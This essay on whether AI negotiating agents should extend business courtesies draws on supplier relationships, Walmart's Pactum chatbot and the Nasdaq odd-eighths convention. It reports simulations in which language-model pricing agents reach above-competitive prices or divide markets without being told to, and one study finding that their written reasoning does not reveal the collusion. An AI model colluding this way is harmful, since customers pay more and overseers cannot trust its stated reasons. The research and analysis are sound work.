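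The law of mistake does not stop a negotiator from demanding the worst terms the other side will accept. In his dissent, Lord Mance quoted an earlier ruling of the Singapore Court of Appeal that "Parties to a contract do not owe a duty of care to each other." Some legal systems impose wider duties of good faith, which may restrain the harshest conduct but still leave plenty of room for hard bargaining. A buyer can normally enforce a valid penalty for a delivery one day late, so a supplier that wants an extra day has to hope the buyer values the relationship.

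## Does restraint pay in procurement and supplier negotiation?

A supplier that needs an extra day will often get it without either side looking at the contract. Macaulay (1963), in *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, drew on interviews with 68 businesspeople and lawyers, mostly in Wisconsin, and found that companies seldom used contract law to settle problems with each other. This is some of the most direct evidence of courtesy between firms, but it relies on self-reports, and Macaulay warned that the sample could easily be biased.

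### Business without reading the contract

Cancelled orders are the clearest example. By law, a buyer who orders 1,000 widgets at $1 each and then backs out owes the seller its expenses so far plus its lost profit. If the seller has spent $200 on steel and expected a $150 profit, it could claim $350. But all ten purchasing agents whom Macaulay asked about this expected to pay only for major expenses, such as scrapped steel, and all 17 salespeople said they often had to accept cancellations. In this example, the seller gives up the $150 profit that a court would award it.

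Firms treated late deliveries in much the same way. Even when a detailed contract covered lateness, the two sides often negotiated as though they had never signed it. One purchasing agent said that if you want to do business again, "you don't read legalistic contract clauses at each other". Buyers also sometimes paid more than the agreed price after an unusual change in circumstances. The interviews contain less evidence about the courtesy of not squeezing a supplier in distress.

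Lawyers and economists call this kind of understanding a relational contract. Both sides keep to it because they value their future dealings, not because a court would enforce it. Kay, in *Think before you tear up an unwritten contract*, credits the idea to Macaulay and the label to the law professor I.R. Macneil. A firm can have both a written contract and a relational one with the same supplier, and the two can have different consequences when a truck arrives on Thursday instead of Wednesday.

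The businesspeople Macaulay studied had selfish reasons to be lenient. Purchasing agents and salespeople gossiped, so unusually demanding buyers became known and tended to get only what they could force out of their suppliers. Buyers also needed goodwill for times of shortage, such as the years after the Second World War, when sellers rationed goods. The law still mattered in the background, because a supplier asking for a favor is in a weaker position than one claiming a right.

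A person's job affected how lenient they wanted to be. Sales staff disliked holding customers to the letter of a contract, and purchasing agents thought contracts were mostly a waste of time. Treasurers and auditors, however, favored contracts as a way to control risk. If a firm hands its purchasing to an AI agent and the finance department writes the agent's rules, the firm may therefore become stricter without anyone having decided to.

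### Roses at Valentine's Day

Kenyan rose farms sell to foreign buyers under agreements that would cost too much to enforce across borders. They can also sell at the Dutch flower auctions, where prices are very high around Valentine's Day. A farm that keeps supplying its regular buyer at the agreed price then gives up the extra money it could earn at auction.

Macchiavello and Morjaria (2015), in *The value of relationships*, used this difference to estimate what the relationships were worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a farm has promised a buyer 50,000 roses at 20 cents each, and the auction price rises to 45 cents. The farm could make an extra $12,500 by breaking its promise. If it delivers anyway, its future business with this buyer must be worth at least $12,500 to it. Microeconomic Insights' *The value of international business relationships* says that a relationship is only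 as valuable as the largest temptation it can resist. The two bond dealers compared a windfall with the value of future forgiveness to decide what to do, while the rose study uses what the farms did to infer the value they must have placed on the future.

Macchiavello and Morjaria found that older relationships were worth more, and that the value of a relationship limited how much the two sides traded. When violence after Kenya's disputed election of December 2007 made it much harder for farms to deliver, deliveries held up best in relationships of intermediate age. Farms had little to protect in new relationships, while long-standing buyers had probably already made up their minds about a farm, so one more delivery would have proved less. An earlier draft of *The Value of Relationships* reported that the more reliable farms kept their relationships longer afterward. This is consistent with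 buyers rewarding reliability, though well-run farms might simply be better at both delivering and keeping buyers.

A farm that sells its promised roses elsewhere is breaking an agreement, so keeping the promise isn't quite a courtesy. But nobody could practically punish the farm in court, and the reason for holding back is the same as it is for a courtesy. An AI agent that judged each sale separately would consider only the $12,500.

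### Pens that nobody else wants

The economists Rajkamal Iyer and Antoinette Schoar ran an experiment closer to squeezing a supplier. They had trained shoppers place real orders with pen wholesalers in Chennai, India, and randomly chose whether each order was for plain or printed pens. A wholesaler can easily resell plain pens, but printed pens are nearly worthless to anyone except the customer who ordered them. Once the wholesaler has printed them, the buyer can demand a lower price, a tactic economists call hold-up.

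The researchers did this with 75 orders, about half of each type, according to IFMR LEAD, an Indian research center. On the day of delivery, the shopper phoned, said their own customer had cancelled and they could not honor the order in full, and offered a reduced price. Wholesalers were more willing to renegotiate when the pens were printed, but Iyer and Schoar report that renegotiation still failed in a substantial fraction of cases.

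Some of those refusals probably cost the wholesalers money. Buyers' upfront payments for printed pens covered only 40% of production costs, so on an order that cost 1,000 rupees to make, the wholesaler would be 600 rupees short if the buyer walked away. A late offer of 300 rupees for otherwise worthless pens would halve the loss, but a wholesaler might still turn it down out of anger, or to discourage other buyers from trying the same trick. The shopper's story was untrue, and a wholesaler had good reason to doubt it.

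Iyer and Schoar (2015), in *Ex Post (In) Efficient Negotiation and Breakdown of Trade*, concluded that firms were generally reluctant to hold each other up. They also found that this reluctance prevented many changes that would have helped both sides, because people feared being seen as taking advantage. A supplier whose costs have jumped may have the same fear about asking to reopen a price. An AI agent could help by inviting such requests and asking for evidence, such as a steel mill's new price list, so that the supplier has less reason to fear seeming greedy.

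### Close ties among dressmakers

A buyer can benefit from being lenient with one supplier even if being lenient with all of them would not help. Uzzi (1996) studied the business ties of all the firms making better-quality dresses in New York and found that firms organized in close networks were more likely to survive than those that dealt with each other at arm's length. Beyond a certain point, though, closer ties were associated with a lower chance of survival.

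Uzzi (1997), in *Social Structure and Competition in Interfirm Networks*, suggests why. Partners who trust each other save time and find arrangements that suit both. But a firm that deals only with close partners suffers badly if one of them fails, and it may not hear about a better fabric or a cheaper workshop. Healthy firms may also attract loyal partners, so close ties may not have caused all of the difference in survival. It would make sense for a firm to let its AI agent be more lenient with some suppliers while still asking others for quotes.

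### When buyers automated price pressure

Before chatbots could negotiate, companies had already automated one kind of hard bargaining through online reverse auctions, in which suppliers bid against each other to offer a buyer the lowest price. General Electric expected to save more than $600 million, or about 5%, in 2001 by putting $12 billion of contracts up for bid online, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Potential Pitfalls of E-Auctions*. The article also describes research by Sandy Jap, a marketing professor, who warned that these auctions could hurt a buyer's long-term performance by creating distrust among its suppliers.

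Jap studied six auctions that a large industrial buyer held for its suppliers. Afterward, both new and existing suppliers were more likely to believe that buyers acted opportunistically. The effect was stronger in open auctions, where suppliers could see competing bids, than in sealed ones. But suppliers in the sealed auctions also became more willing to make investments specifically for this buyer. So suspicious suppliers don't always withdraw, and how a buyer applies price pressure seems to matter as well as how much.

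According to *Online Reverse Auctions for Procurement of Services*, many companies rushed to copy General Electric, but adoption soon slowed because of the damage this competition did. Jap measured suppliers' attitudes but not what their distrust eventually cost the buyer, so it is hard to say whether General Electric's 5% was a good bargain.

### Walmart's chatbot

Since 2021, Walmart has used software from a company called Pactum to negotiate with suppliers. At first Walmart used it mainly for equipment, such as shopping carts, rather than goods it sells. These suppliers are usually too small for a human buyer to spend much time on.

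People decide in advance what negotiation software may do. Kahn (2021), in *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions*, describes how Pactum's staff ask the customer which prices, delivery terms, payment dates and quality guarantees it wants, and which of these it would trade for others. The customer also sets red lines that the software cannot cross. The software then questions the supplier by chat to learn its preferences, and looks for the deal worth most to the customer while trying to leave the supplier satisfied. Remko van Hoek, a professor who studied Walmart's system with its executives, calls this "controlled AI" in Walton College's *Cultivating Innovation at the Intersection of Academia and Industry*. Buyers develop the scenarios and choose the suppliers to approach, and the software carries the scenarios out.

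Paying a supplier early in exchange for a discount can benefit both sides. Suppose Walmart owes a supplier $100,000 and can borrow at 5% a year, while the supplier borrows at 12%. Paying 30 days sooner costs Walmart about $411 and saves the supplier about $986, so both gain if the discount is between those amounts.

The size of the discount shows how much restraint the software exercises. Suppose the supplier is desperate for cash and can borrow only at 30%. Early payment is then worth about $2,466 to it, so it might agree to a $2,400 discount, though paying early costs Walmart only $411. The software asks questions to find out what suppliers value, so it may well discover this. A firm that did not want to squeeze suppliers in distress could cap the discount at, say, $700 for everyone. It would give up some profit on the most desperate suppliers, but no one would have to judge which of them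 deserved leniency.

*Let A.I. Do the Talking* cites a Bloomberg report that Walmart's negotiation software reached deals with 68% of the suppliers it approached and saved about 3%. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reports that the software took days to do what used to take weeks and could negotiate with 2,000 suppliers at once.

Most other savings figures come from Pactum, which has an interest in reporting large savings. Pactum's *Indirect procurement Run autonomously* gives separate average savings for purchases with and without competing suppliers. The totals in Pactum's case study of an unnamed manufacturer work out to a much smaller percentage.

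| Purchases | Reported saving | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart's early deals | 2.8–6.8% gain in profitability per deal | Pactum's co-founder, quoted by Kahn |
| Walmart, since 2021 | About 3% | Bloomberg, cited in *Let A.I. Do the Talking* |
| Pactum's customers, competing suppliers | 11% on average | Pactum |
| Pactum's customers, single supplier | 5.2% on average | Pactum |
| Global manufacturer, over 11,000 negotiations | About 0.9% ($1.2 million on $131 million) | Calculated from Pactum |

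None of these figures subtracts any cost to the relationship with the supplier.

### Agents that close deals on their own

Firms have since given these systems more freedom. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, report that Walmart's AI negotiates replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval. At the shipping company Maersk, an expert still approves the final agreement, and Vodafone has used a partly autonomous system for maintenance contracts. By July 2026 all three companies were using AI negotiators at scale to sign binding contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). Pactum's *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous* lists more than 50 large customers and reports that at one of them, Honeywell, its software has completed over 2,500 negotiations and improved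 payment terms by 10%.

A Pactum director said in Procurement Magazine (2025) that retailers were using agents to standardize allowances and payment conditions across thousands of suppliers, and that this sometimes mattered far more than the savings on price. Standardizing terms removes exceptions, which can hurt suppliers who end up waiting longer to be paid. Some of these exceptions may be errors or relics, but others may be courtesies, such as faster payment for a small firm that once had a bad year. A system that has only the terms can't distinguish the courtesies from the errors.

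Software also makes it easy to keep asking. Pactum's *Capture savings* advertises that with one click, a customer can relaunch a negotiation with suppliers who declined. A human buyer might feel awkward going back to someone who had just said no. Van Hoek praised Walmart for treating a deal as final, since reopening yesterday's agreement frustrates suppliers and can border on unethical. A firm could build that courtesy into its software by limiting how often the agent may ask again.

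These systems mostly negotiate terms, whereas the courtesies Macaulay found mostly came later, when someone cancelled an order or delivered late. The published results therefore provide a little evidence about whether agents press too hard on price, and almost none about whether they would excuse a late delivery. Pactum's software passes anything outside its limits to the customer's staff, so a person may still decide such cases. But if a firm has cut its purchasing staff, there may be nobody left who knows the supplier well enough to decide.

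### Fairness without friendship

Human relationships also have drawbacks that a machine can avoid. Macaulay described salespeople taking purchasing agents to dinner and giving them Christmas presents. A buyer's engineers might return a seller's help by writing specifications that only that seller could meet. The people involved may see such favors as loyalty, while their employer overpays and a better supplier never gets a chance. Kahn noted that a supplier can't get a better deal from Pactum's chatbot by offering dinner or a round of golf.

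Favoritism can also follow social lines. In an earlier experiment in the Indian pen market, described in *Are there Cultural Determinants of Entrepreneurship?*, Iyer and Schoar (2008) sent shoppers from different communities to wholesalers and found that prices were lower when shopper and wholesaler shared a community. Insiders may see this as courtesy, but outsiders pay more for the same pens. Software that ignored community would treat both alike, although software that learned its prices from old deals could reproduce the difference.

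Many small suppliers had no relationship with Walmart that a chatbot could damage. Van Hoek said that without the chatbot they would have had to accept Walmart's standard terms, so it gave them a chance to discuss them. Pactum's co-founder told Kahn that some suppliers felt more "heard" by the chatbot than by the company's own staff, though Kahn added that others might take offense at being left to a chatbot.

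The surveys had similar results, but they have weaknesses. Bloomberg reported that three out of four Walmart suppliers preferred negotiating with the AI, according to Gizmodo. Pactum puts the share at 82% for a later campaign about payment terms. In an interview with Pactum in Procurement Magazine (2026), the figure was 80%, and those suppliers also considered the outcome fair. Suppliers may hesitate to criticize a system that their largest customer has just introduced, and those who refused to use it may not have answered. Many were also comparing the AI with an overworked buyer who had no time for them, which is a low standard.

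### Has anyone measured the lost goodwill?

No published study appears to have measured how much goodwill firms lose by negotiating through AI. Thunderbird's *Pactum's AI Contract Negotiations*, a business school case, mentions that companies had difficulty maintaining supplier relationships but does not quantify the loss. Jap's surveys are the nearest substitute, but they concern auctions. Experiments in which AI agents bargain with each other don't measure the loss either, because a supplier in a laboratory has no later deliveries to withhold.

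The manufacturer in Pactum's case study saved about $109 per negotiation. If replacing a supplier costs $5,000 (an invented figure), an agent that raised the chance of losing one by more than about two percentage points would cost more than it saved. An agent that made suppliers feel heard might lower that chance, which would make the true savings higher than Pactum reports.

A large buyer could test fairly cheaply whether restraint pays by randomly assigning small suppliers to a hard-bargaining agent, a more lenient one, or its existing standard terms, and following them for two or three years. It could record late deliveries, refusals to quote and price increases. The results would probably be most informative during a shortage, when suppliers have to choose which customers to serve first, as the rose farms did during the violence in Kenya.

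## When does a courtesy between counterparties harm outsiders?

A buyer who gives a late supplier an extra day bears the delay itself. In other cases, two firms go easy on each other and harm an outsider. If the firms are competitors, their restraint can amount to a cartel, even when the people involved think of it as good manners. This is the most serious objection to courteous AI agents, and the best evidence for it comes from Nasdaq. In the early 1990s, dealers there kept their customers' costs high by following a rule that many of them called an ethic. The case is closely relevant because these dealers were each other's counterparties as well as competitors.

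### The missing eighths

A Nasdaq dealer displayed a bid, the price at which it would buy a stock, and a higher ask, the price at which it would sell. Most prices moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. Small customers usually traded at the best displayed prices, so they paid the gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask, which traders call the inside spread. If those prices were $20 and $20¼, a customer who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them lost $250. If just one dealer raised its bid to $20⅛, the loss fell to $125.

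In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, Christie and Schultz (1994) found that dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths, such as ⅛ or ⅜, for 70 of 100 actively traded stocks, including Apple. Without odd eighths, the inside spread could not fall below 25 cents.

Newspapers reported the finding on May 26 and 27, 1994. On May 27, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft suddenly began using odd eighths, and spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994, *Why Did Nasdaq Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-8th Quotes*). Apple followed on the next trading day. Publicity may not be the only cause, because more than 100 dealers' representatives had met on May 24 to discuss wide spreads.

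The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 1996), which regulates American stock markets, described the rule behind the pattern in a report on its investigation. A dealer whose own bid and ask were at least 75 cents apart was supposed to quote only in even eighths. To use odd eighths, a dealer first had to narrow that gap, which made unwanted trades more likely. More than 90% of the American stocks priced above $10 on Nasdaq's main list fitted the rule.

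Dealers who broke the convention received harassing phone calls, and others sometimes refused to trade with them. One trader told the SEC that the calls had worked on him when he was a junior because "I wanted to be accepted". The Department of Justice's *United States v. Alex. Brown & Sons, Inc., et al* (1996) draws on more than 225 depositions and about 4,500 hours of taped calls. On one tape, a trader complains that someone quoting in eighths is "embarrassing your firm". Other dealers put firms that kept narrowing spreads on "last call", trading with them only when the market was turning against them or nobody else was available.

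One of the calls looked like a courtesy over a typing error. A trader meant to raise her bid by a quarter but raised it by an eighth. Someone from another firm phoned to ask why she was quoting in eighths, and she corrected the bid. The higher bid happened to help anyone selling to her, but calls like this kept odd-eighth quotes off the screen.

The rule, which officials called a convention, was a social norm in Bicchieri's terms because a dealer could sometimes gain by breaking it. One trader testified to moving a bid by a quarter even when, in the trader's words, "I would much rather buy it at an eighth". Senior traders taught juniors that the rule was the professional way to quote. An AI agent that learned how to behave from what dealers did and what they punished would have learned this rule too.

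Dealers also did each other individual favors at customers' expense. On June 17, 1994, a dealer was bidding $18¼ for shares in the power company AES. Another dealer, who had a customer's order to sell, phoned and asked for a lower bid in order to buy the shares for less. The first dealer dropped the bid to $18, and the caller bought 8,000 shares from the customer at that price, which cost the customer $2,000. The SEC found that dealers agreed to such requests because they expected the same favor in return.

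The theory of repeated games helps explain why this kind of restraint lasts. When one dealer forgives another's $909,000 error, their combined profit doesn't change, but when both keep their spreads wide, both profit at their customers' expense. Self-interest may therefore sustain a cartel more easily than it sustains forgiveness of typing errors.

### The dealers' defense

In *An Explanation for Nasdaq Price Movements*, Nasdaq's president, Hardiman, argued that it made sense for prices to move in bigger steps because the trades were large. Nearly half of Nasdaq's volume came from blocks of 10,000 shares or more, and he said investors expected to trade large amounts at a single price.

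The Financial Economists Roundtable's *Statement on The Structure of the Nasdaq Stock Market* (1995) doubted that collusion could last among as many as 60 dealers when other firms could easily join them. But it agreed that Nasdaq's spreads were substantially wider than the New York Stock Exchange's, even after allowing for differences between the stocks.

The number of dealers is a weaker defense than it seems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that n dealers share a profit of $600 per period by keeping spreads wide. One of them could undercut the rest and take the whole $600 once, after which competition would wipe out the profit for good. With δ again standing for the value today of a dollar next period, holding back pays when

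(600/n) × 1/(1−δ) ≥ 600, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is 0.5 for two dealers and about 0.983 for 60. Nasdaq dealers changed their quotes many times a day, so the next period was only minutes away and δ was very close to 1. Easy entry is a better argument, since every newcomer would reduce the other dealers' shares of the profit, but a newcomer needed the established dealers to trade with it.

Another explanation is preference trading, in which brokers send their orders to a chosen dealer who matches the best displayed price. A dealer who improves its quote may then attract few extra orders. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* argues that this explains the missing odd-eighth quotes without any collusion. Experts hired by the dealers' lawyers also called collusion "extraordinarily unlikely", according to Cornerstone Research's *Nasdaq Market Makers Antitrust Litigation*.

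Preference trading probably did weaken the incentive to compete, but it doesn't explain why dealers phoned each other to complain about narrow spreads. The dealers' behavior on Instinet, a private and anonymous trading system, also counts against them, because there they used odd and even eighths almost equally for the same stocks. The average trade was about 1,600 shares on Instinet and 1,900 on Nasdaq, so trade size can't explain the difference. The SEC thought anonymity mattered, but less than the fact that Instinet's prices did not affect what dealers charged the public.

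Dealers may have found it easier to punish rule-breakers when quotes carried names. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) predicted that dealers would use odd price steps more often when they could quote anonymously, and found evidence consistent with this. Anonymity makes it harder for dealers to forgive each other's errors, but here it probably helped customers.

The Department of Justice argued that the practice had become illegal price-fixing, although it found no evidence of an agreement in a "smoke-filled room" and no witness could explain how the rule began. Twenty-four firms accepted a settlement that let each set its own quotes but banned them from agreeing on spreads or harassing firms that narrowed them. It also required them to record and listen to a sample of their traders' calls. In a separate case, 37 brokerages paid investors $1.03 billion while denying wrongdoing, as CBS News'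 *$1B Nasdaq Settlement OK'd* reported.

Across 224 heavily traded stocks, the average inside spread fell from 44 cents in December 1993 to 32 cents in March 1996, though other changes in the market may have contributed to the drop. The narrower spread would save a customer $120 on 1,000 shares bought and sold at the quoted prices. Whatever the law should have called the practice, the quotes and the phone calls are strong evidence that a norm of professional courtesy cost outsiders money.

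### Restraint without a phone call

Pricing software can learn not to undercut rivals even if they never complain. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues simulated markets in which sellers used Q-learning, a method that tries different prices and keeps a running estimate of the present and future profit from each. If rivals respond to price cuts with their own, a program can learn that cutting is unprofitable. Prices settled above the competitive level, although nobody had programmed the sellers to cooperate.

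Fish and colleagues later found the same with language models. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that the researchers tested whether the models would reach high prices without being told to collude. Changing the wording of the instructions affected how high prices went, but prices stayed above the competitive level.

Real sellers differ more than the sellers in these simulations. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers to test whether high prices would survive. Their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1 and could see their own prices, sales and profits, but not how demand depended on price.

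| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent, one focused on immediate profit | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| A larger model and a smaller one, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program also prevented lasting coordination. The larger and smaller models coordinated well because the larger one led on price and the smaller one followed.

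How a seller sets up its agent can also affect prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues simulated a market where customers always buy from the cheapest seller (*How language model agents reshape price competition*, 2026). Agents that saw the full record of their rivals' prices and chose a new price every period could keep prices high when competing with each other, while agents that saw summaries and planned 25 periods at a time moved toward competitive prices. A firm might therefore make high prices more likely just by choosing what data to give its agent.

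Economists disagree about how far such results apply to real markets. Bichler and colleagues found that most standard learning programs, unlike the language models, eventually reached competitive prices in this market. But when neither program used its rival's prices to learn, reaching them typically took about 600,000 periods, or almost 70 years for a shop that changed its prices every hour. The simulations' final prices are therefore a poor guide to what customers would pay in the meantime.

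The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Keppo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Assad and colleagues, which found that pricing software raised profit margins only when all the local competitors adopted it. This shows that the problem also occurs in real markets, although coordination is easier for petrol stations because they have few nearby rivals and sell nearly identical products. Keppo and colleagues consider language-model pricing too recent for a similar study.

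These results suggest that collusion would be fragile in a market with many different sellers. But firms may buy similar agents from the same few suppliers and give them similar goals, which would make real markets more like the two-agent simulations. The risk seems greatest where a few sellers can see each other's prices and use similar software.

Courtesy could add to the risk of collusion. Keppo and colleagues' patient agents explained their high prices partly as a way to avoid destructive price wars, which sounds a lot like consideration for a competitor. The experiments did not test whether training an agent to be considerate would push prices higher. An explicit instruction to avoid collusion affected the behavior of agents running on GPT-5-mini, so a designer can at least try to separate courtesy from collusion. But Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models in *Faithful yet Collusive*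 and concluded that reading an agent's written reasoning is not enough to rule out collusion.

### Courtesies for members only

A courtesy can also harm the outsiders it excludes. Nasdaq dealers told each other about customers' orders, and sometimes the customers' identities, and called this professional or courteous. They did not usually extend this courtesy to the customers, who might have got better prices if the dealers had kept the orders private. Dealers who refused to take part received less information and fewer chances to trade.

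Some dealers also broke the rules by refusing to honor their displayed quotes for firms they disliked, including options dealers and brokers who made heavy use of the automatic system that the SOES bandits had exploited. The SEC (1999) imposed more than $26 million in penalties on 28 firms for this and other misconduct. The firms settled without admitting or denying the charges.

A courtesy can exclude outsiders even when no one is hostile to them. A dealer that forgives errors only to protect its future business has little reason to forgive a newcomer, who may not survive a first big loss. An AI agent could make this worse by estimating precisely how much each counterparty's goodwill is worth. It would then forgive a large bank's mistake but hold a small trader to the same one.

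A designer could prevent this by having the agent apply one standard to everyone. For example, it could cancel any trade priced more than 10% away from the market if the other side reports the error within five minutes. The agent could still refuse counterparties who keep asking, but it would have to judge them on their own record, not on their size, nationality or connections.

### Four questions to ask about a courtesy

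These cases suggest four questions to ask before giving an agent a courtesy to follow. Who is worse off because of it? Could the firms disclose the practice publicly, including to their customers? Do newcomers receive it on the same terms? Does it concern accidents or price competition?

| Practice | Who bears the cost? | Could firms publish it? | Do newcomers receive it? | Accident or price competition? |
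|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling a typing error | The firm giving up the windfall | Yes | Yes, if one standard covers everyone | Accident |
| Not trading on a stale quote | Mainly the trader who holds back | Yes | Only if it protects every dealer | Some of both |
| Easing terms for a distressed supplier | The buyer | Yes | Depends on the buyer's policy | Price, but not between rivals |
| Nasdaq's pricing convention | Customers | Not comfortably | Yes, if they comply | Price competition |
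| Leaving a rival's customers alone | Those customers | No | No | Price competition |

Cancelling a trade made because of a typing error is easy to justify, as long as the price was plainly wrong and the agent treats strangers and friends alike. If anyone has already relied on the trade, correcting the price is better than cancelling.

The courtesy of not trading on a dealer's stale quote is harder to judge, because it can lower trading costs but weakens the incentive to keep prices current. It would also be unfair if established dealers extended it only to each other. Frequent auctions would avoid that unfairness because they protect every dealer equally.

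Helping a distressed supplier affects the price, but a buyer and its supplier do not compete for the same customers, and the buyer can decide on its own to leave the supplier a tolerable deal. If rival buyers agreed on how generous to be, they would be coordinating their terms, and the practice would need much closer scrutiny.

Nasdaq's convention shows why no single question is enough. A traders' association warned in its 1989 newsletter that breaking the convention was "clearly UNETHICAL", so the dealers were willing to publish it to each other. They were also happy to teach it to newcomers. But it fails because customers paid for it and it limited price competition. An agent should not follow a practice that fails on both counts, however polite it seems.

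Leaving a rival's customers alone fails on every question. Suppose two cleaning companies use AI agents to bid for office contracts. Whenever one agent bids for the other company's client, the other agent retaliates by bidding for one of the first company's clients, and both companies lose money. The agents might learn to stay away from each other's clients, who would then pay more because they received only one serious offer. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a similar result from a 2024 simulation, in which language-model firms that sold several products divided the markets between them without communicating.

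A firm could reduce this danger by keeping the forgiveness of errors separate from pricing. One process could handle reported errors under a published policy, while another set prices and chose which customers to approach, with instructions to compete for all of them. The pricing process would not need information about which rivals had recently forgiven errors.

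## May an agent give up its principal's money out of courtesy?

A firm that forgives typing errors under a published policy may harm no outsider, but the forgiveness still costs someone money. If an AI agent lets the bond dealer out of the trade at 10.1, the agent's principal, who may never have heard of the courtesy, loses the $909,000.

Suppose the principal is a pension fund with $10 billion. Returning the money would cost a saver with $100,000 in the fund about $9. Most savers would not miss it, but nobody asked them, and they pay the fund's managers to invest their money, not give it away. The managers who kept Citibank's mistaken payment on the Revlon loan were also handling other people's money.

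Whether the agent may return the windfall depends largely on whether the principal had a right to it. If returning it is a gift, the agent needs permission, as an employee would to give away office furniture. If the fund owes the money to the dealer, an agent that returns it is only paying a debt. Philosophers who write about competition disagree on how to tell a gift from a debt, and they mostly had cases other than typing errors in mind.

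### Is business a game?

The best-known defense of taking every lawful advantage is Albert Carr's 1968 Harvard Business Review article, which compared business to poker. "No one expects poker to be played on the ethical principles preached in churches," Carr wrote, as quoted in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*. A teaching outline, *Albert Carr “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”*, summarizes his argument that typical business practices break the rules of ordinary morality, that most businesspeople accept them anyway, and that a firm that refuses to use them puts itself at a serious disadvantage. On this view, an agent that gives up a lawful gain handles its principal's money badly.

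Carr was writing about bluffing, though, which every poker player expects and can guard against, whereas a mistyped price is an accident. If fairness depends on what the players accept, then forgiveness is part of the game for bond dealers who routinely let each other out of typing errors. The same reasoning would excuse the Nasdaq dealers' pricing convention, since they accepted that too. Carr's argument therefore gives an agent a reason to learn the local customs, but it is not much help when the players disagree about them or when half the players are new machines.

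Dees and Cramton (1991), in *Shrewd Bargaining on the Moral Frontier*, tried to explain why businesspeople care so much about what their peers do. They ground moral obligations in trust that others will follow the same rules, so the obligation weakens when there is no basis for that trust. Their main example is misleading the other side about the terms one would accept. In the bond case, the fund would owe forgiveness to a dealer who would probably forgive the fund's own mistakes, and less to one known for keeping the gains from other people's mistakes.

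This is close to Bicchieri's account of social norms, except that it concerns what people owe each other and not just what they prefer. In *Promoting honesty in negotiation*, Cramton and Dees mention the philosopher John Boatright's suggestion that their theory is really Hobbesian. Thomas Hobbes thought people were not bound to keep rules that others would break at their expense. The danger is that anyone who wants the money can decide that the other side is untrustworthy. An agent instructed to maximize profit would have a strong incentive to reach that conclusion, so it should need some evidence, such as a record of the dealer refusing similar requests.

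The philosopher Joseph Heath argues that society lets firms compete roughly because competition usually gives customers better products at lower prices. This justifies tactics that would be unkind elsewhere, such as taking a rival's best customer, but not tactics that profit from a market failure. By this standard, keeping bonds bought at 10.1 is wrong, because it doesn't make prices more accurate or products better, and it leads dealers to spend more on protecting themselves. The Nasdaq convention is also wrong by this standard, which is hard to show using Carr's approach. Heath's standard gives a less certain answer about trading on stale quotes, because economists first have to work out how much such trading improves prices.

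In *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), Arthur Applbaum discusses lawyers and other professionals who do things for clients that would be wrong if they did them for themselves. He argues that a professional role does not change what the act is. A lawyer who misleads a jury is still misleading people, whatever the profession calls it. Similarly, a fund cannot acquire a right to the dealer's money by having an agent take it, and the agent's designer cannot answer every complaint by pointing to the agent's instructions. This only removes an excuse for keeping the money, and someone still has to show that keeping it was wrong.

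One argument that a principal owes such courtesies appeals to the duty of fair play. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed in 1955 that people who benefit from a cooperative practice should bear their share of its burdens, and John Rawls developed the idea. On this view, a fund whose counterparties have forgiven its typing errors owes the same to others. Robert Nozick objected with the example of neighbors who take turns entertaining the street over loudspeakers. He argued that a resident who has enjoyed listening from the window, but never agreed to the scheme, does not have to take a turn.

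The fund could make Nozick's reply if dealers had forgiven its errors without being asked, but hardly if it had asked them to. This suggests that an AI agent should never ask for a favor that its principal would refuse to grant others. A firm whose machines seldom err could still announce that it will neither ask for forgiveness nor give it, which would be cold but not unfair.

By Heath's approach, the fund should not keep the $909,000, and the other two theories imply the same if the fund has relied on the dealers' forgiveness. If so, an agent that returns the money is not being generous at the savers' expense. Easing terms for a supplier short of cash is much more like a gift. The supplier made no mistake, and Heath thinks hard bargaining over price is part of what competition is for, so the principal's permission matters more in that case.

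### When a lawyer notices the other side's mistake

Lawyers are the best-documented human agents with this problem. They owe loyalty to a client, they often deal with the same opposing lawyers more than once, and their professional bodies have published advice on what to do when the other side makes a mistake. That advice varies within the United States. Spahn (2018), in *Confidentiality*, notes that the American Bar Association (ABA) only suggests model rules, while each state adopts its own binding ones.

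Suppose two companies negotiate a sale, and the seller's lawyer leaves an agreed price adjustment out of the contract. The buyer's lawyer notices that the omission saves the buyer money. According to a summary on Ezel, a legal website, the ABA considered an omission of this kind in 1986 and advised the lawyer to contact the other side and correct it. The ABA added that the lawyer need not consult the client first, because the client has no right to take unfair advantage of the error.

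The Maryland State Bar Association's *Ethics Docket No. 1989-44* concerns a similar case, in which the other party's lawyer had drafted contracts that left out some terms the parties had apparently agreed on. According to a Maryland Courts document, one bar committee answered this kind of question by saying that the lawyer should tell the client about the omission and its consequences, and must keep quiet if the client says to. This committee and the ABA have the same disagreement about gifts and debts. The ABA thinks the client has nothing to decide, while the committee treats the other side's slip as confidential information that belongs to the client.

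California's state bar requires less of the lawyer. It concluded in 2013 that a lawyer has no ethical duty to point out a mistake in contract language that the lawyer did nothing to cause, according to Bloomberg Law's *Attorney Need Not Alert Opposing Counsel To Error* (2013). The answer changes if the lawyer contributed to the mistake. In one of the bar's examples, a lawyer altered a contract and later found that the marked-up copy sent to the other side did not show the change. Staying silent might be deceit or fraud, and if the client forbids disclosure, the lawyer may have to withdraw from the case.

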